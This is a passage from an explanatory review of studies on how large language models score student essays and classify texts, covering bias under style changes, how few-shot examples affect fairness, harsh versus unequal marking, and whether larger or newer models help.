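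This makes the essay result harder to interpret. Putting an argument into slang may also make it vaguer, and no human graded the altered versions, so teachers following the same instructions might have deducted points too. The experiment also used only 20 essay questions, and the researchers wrote the answers themselves. It does show that telling a model to ignore style isn't enough.

*Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) used 5,875 essays by American students in Grades 7 to 10. A program added spelling errors or replaced some English words with Spanish ones, changing 20% to 80% of the eligible words. GPT-4o scored the essays for content from 0 to 100, with instructions to ignore language errors. Meng and colleagues also had it score each original essay twice to measure how much scores vary when the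 text is unchanged.

Scores generally fell as the program changed more words, and spelling errors had the largest effect, partly because every word was eligible for them. Among the weakest essays, the average shift was small, but individual scores became much less predictable. After the program replaced 40% of the eligible words with similar Spanish ones, one essay rose from 15 to 60 and another fell from 45 to 0. These are the most extreme cases, and GPT-4o scored each altered version only once. But each student gets one score, so a group's average can be fair while many of its members get the wrong mark. OSA would detect this, but OSD and SMD would not.

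Few real students misspell most of their words, so the largest changes in this experiment have little relevance to classrooms. Both experiments measure how a change in style affects a model's output, but a disparity between real groups also depends on how often each group writes in that style.

### The examples in the prompt

A school with a few hundred labelled texts can put some of them into the prompt as examples, but must choose which. Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, studied this choice on three tasks outside education: predicting occupations from biographies, identifying the mood of tweets, and detecting offensive online posts. They tested 12 models with no examples and with ten examples chosen in five ways. They measured fairness as the largest difference in true positive rate between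 groups.

Adding random examples improved accuracy about 70% of the time and made fairness worse about 60% of the time. On the offensive posts, a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 had a gap of 0.07 between the racial groups that the posts targeted when it was given no examples. With ten examples chosen to be as varied as possible, the gap rose to 0.51, although overall performance fell only slightly. Flan-UL2's gap shrank instead, from 0.29 without examples to between 0.14 and 0.18 with any of the five selections.

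Using examples from the same group as the text being classified did not reliably help, nor did using a balanced mixture of groups. Fine-tuned BERT-type models tended to be more accurate and less fair than the prompted LLMs, but some LLMs had small gaps only because they performed badly for every group.

These models are old, and the tasks are not school tasks. But the essay studies don't settle the question, because neither varied which students had written the example essays in the prompt. Yang and colleagues used three randomly chosen essays, and Huang and Wilson used five. If the effect is as erratic for essays as it was for posts, a school should test several sets of examples on each group before choosing one.

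### Harsh marking and unequal marking

A model can score essays too harshly without being harsher on one group than on another. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models on essays from three collections, with no examples or fine-tuning. On essays by English language learners, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar and spelling conventions about a point lower than human raters did on a 1-to-5 scale. On American students' essays with a single overall score, its average was only 0.05 points below the human average when the prompt included the full rubric.

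The one-point deduction can't show a gap between learners and other students, because that collection contains only learners' essays. The model might grade everyone's grammar just as severely. Comparing the two collections doesn't settle this either, since one has separate scores for each skill and the other has a single score.

If a model scores everybody one point too low, a school can correct the scores by adding one point. If it scores learners 1.2 points too low and others 0.8 points too low, adding one point leaves learners 0.2 too low and others 0.2 too high, so the gap between them is still 0.4.

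Detecting the two problems also takes very different amounts of data. Kucia and colleagues found that five essays were usually enough to detect the harshness on learners' essays. That figure is optimistic, because they kept adding essays until the interval excluded zero, which makes a chance result more likely. Still, a one-point error is easy to detect. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, detecting a gap of 0.2 points between two groups with 80% power takes about 190 essays from each group.

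When there is a pass mark, a model that is equally harsh on two groups can still affect their failure rates unequally. Suppose the groups have average scores of 70 and 62, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 50. If the model takes five points from everyone, the failure rate rises from 2% to 7% in the first group and from 12% to 24% in the second. A metric that compares the model's scoring errors between the groups would show no difference, because the errors are identical.

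Kucia and colleagues also compared how strongly scores depended on essay length. On the American essays, the correlation between length and score was 0.71 for human raters and 0.47 for the 70-billion-parameter model, so switching to the model might help groups that write shorter essays. On the learners' essays, the correlation was 0.18 for human raters and 0.33 for the model, so switching could hurt students who write shorter essays.

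### Does a larger model help?

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to compare different sizes of the same model family, using the same data and tuning. Kucia and colleagues came close by running three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same essays with the same prompts and no tuning. The table gives each collection's results for the prompt that worked best for the 70-billion-parameter model. Bias is the average model score minus the average human score.

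| Essays | Measure | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American students, one overall score | QWK | 0.463 | 0.601 | 0.592 |
| | Bias | −0.44 | −0.05 | −0.34 |
| English language learners, six skills | QWK | 0.184 | 0.321 | 0.201 |
| | Bias | −1.04 | −0.66 | −1.06 |
| Learners of English as a foreign language, three skills | QWK | 0.267 | 0.414 | 0.371 |
| | Bias | −0.64 | −0.19 | −0.39 |

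The Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better than the 8-billion version on every collection, but the 405-billion version had worse agreement and marked more harshly than the 70-billion one. About 70 billion parameters may not be the best size in general, because the three versions may also differ in how well their instruction training suits essay scoring. OpenAI's two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, did much worse than the Llama models of similar size, and the larger one was not consistently better than the smaller.

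Model size isn't a reliable guide to accuracy after fine-tuning either. In Gayed's earlier work, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored essays more accurately than a 70-billion-parameter Llama after both were fine-tuned with the same 480 essays and LoRA settings. The models come from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a school can't assume the bigger model will be more accurate.

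None of these comparisons measured gaps between groups of students. Aguirre and colleagues measured group gaps for small and large versions of several models, but many of these models did worse than random guessing on the offensive posts, and none was consistently the fairest across the three datasets. So whether larger models reduce disparities in scoring student texts, with data and tuning held constant, remains untested.

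### The newest models

The most recent commercial models in these comparisons of student groups are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025. Corsi and colleagues' marking study used newer models but compared universities rather than groups of students. Preprint archives don't seem to contain any audits that compare student groups using the models released in late 2026, though testing companies may have run some without publishing them.

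Newer models may well score more accurately, but Gayed's results show why higher average accuracy wouldn't establish whether they are fair. Meng and colleagues warn that an audit of one LLM is likely to go out of date quickly and advise schools to repeat it close to the time of use. This particularly affects schools that prompt a commercial model, because the company can replace or update it during the year. A downloaded model such as Gayed's doesn't change unless the school changes it, so an audit of it stays relevant until the students, the questions or the human standard change.
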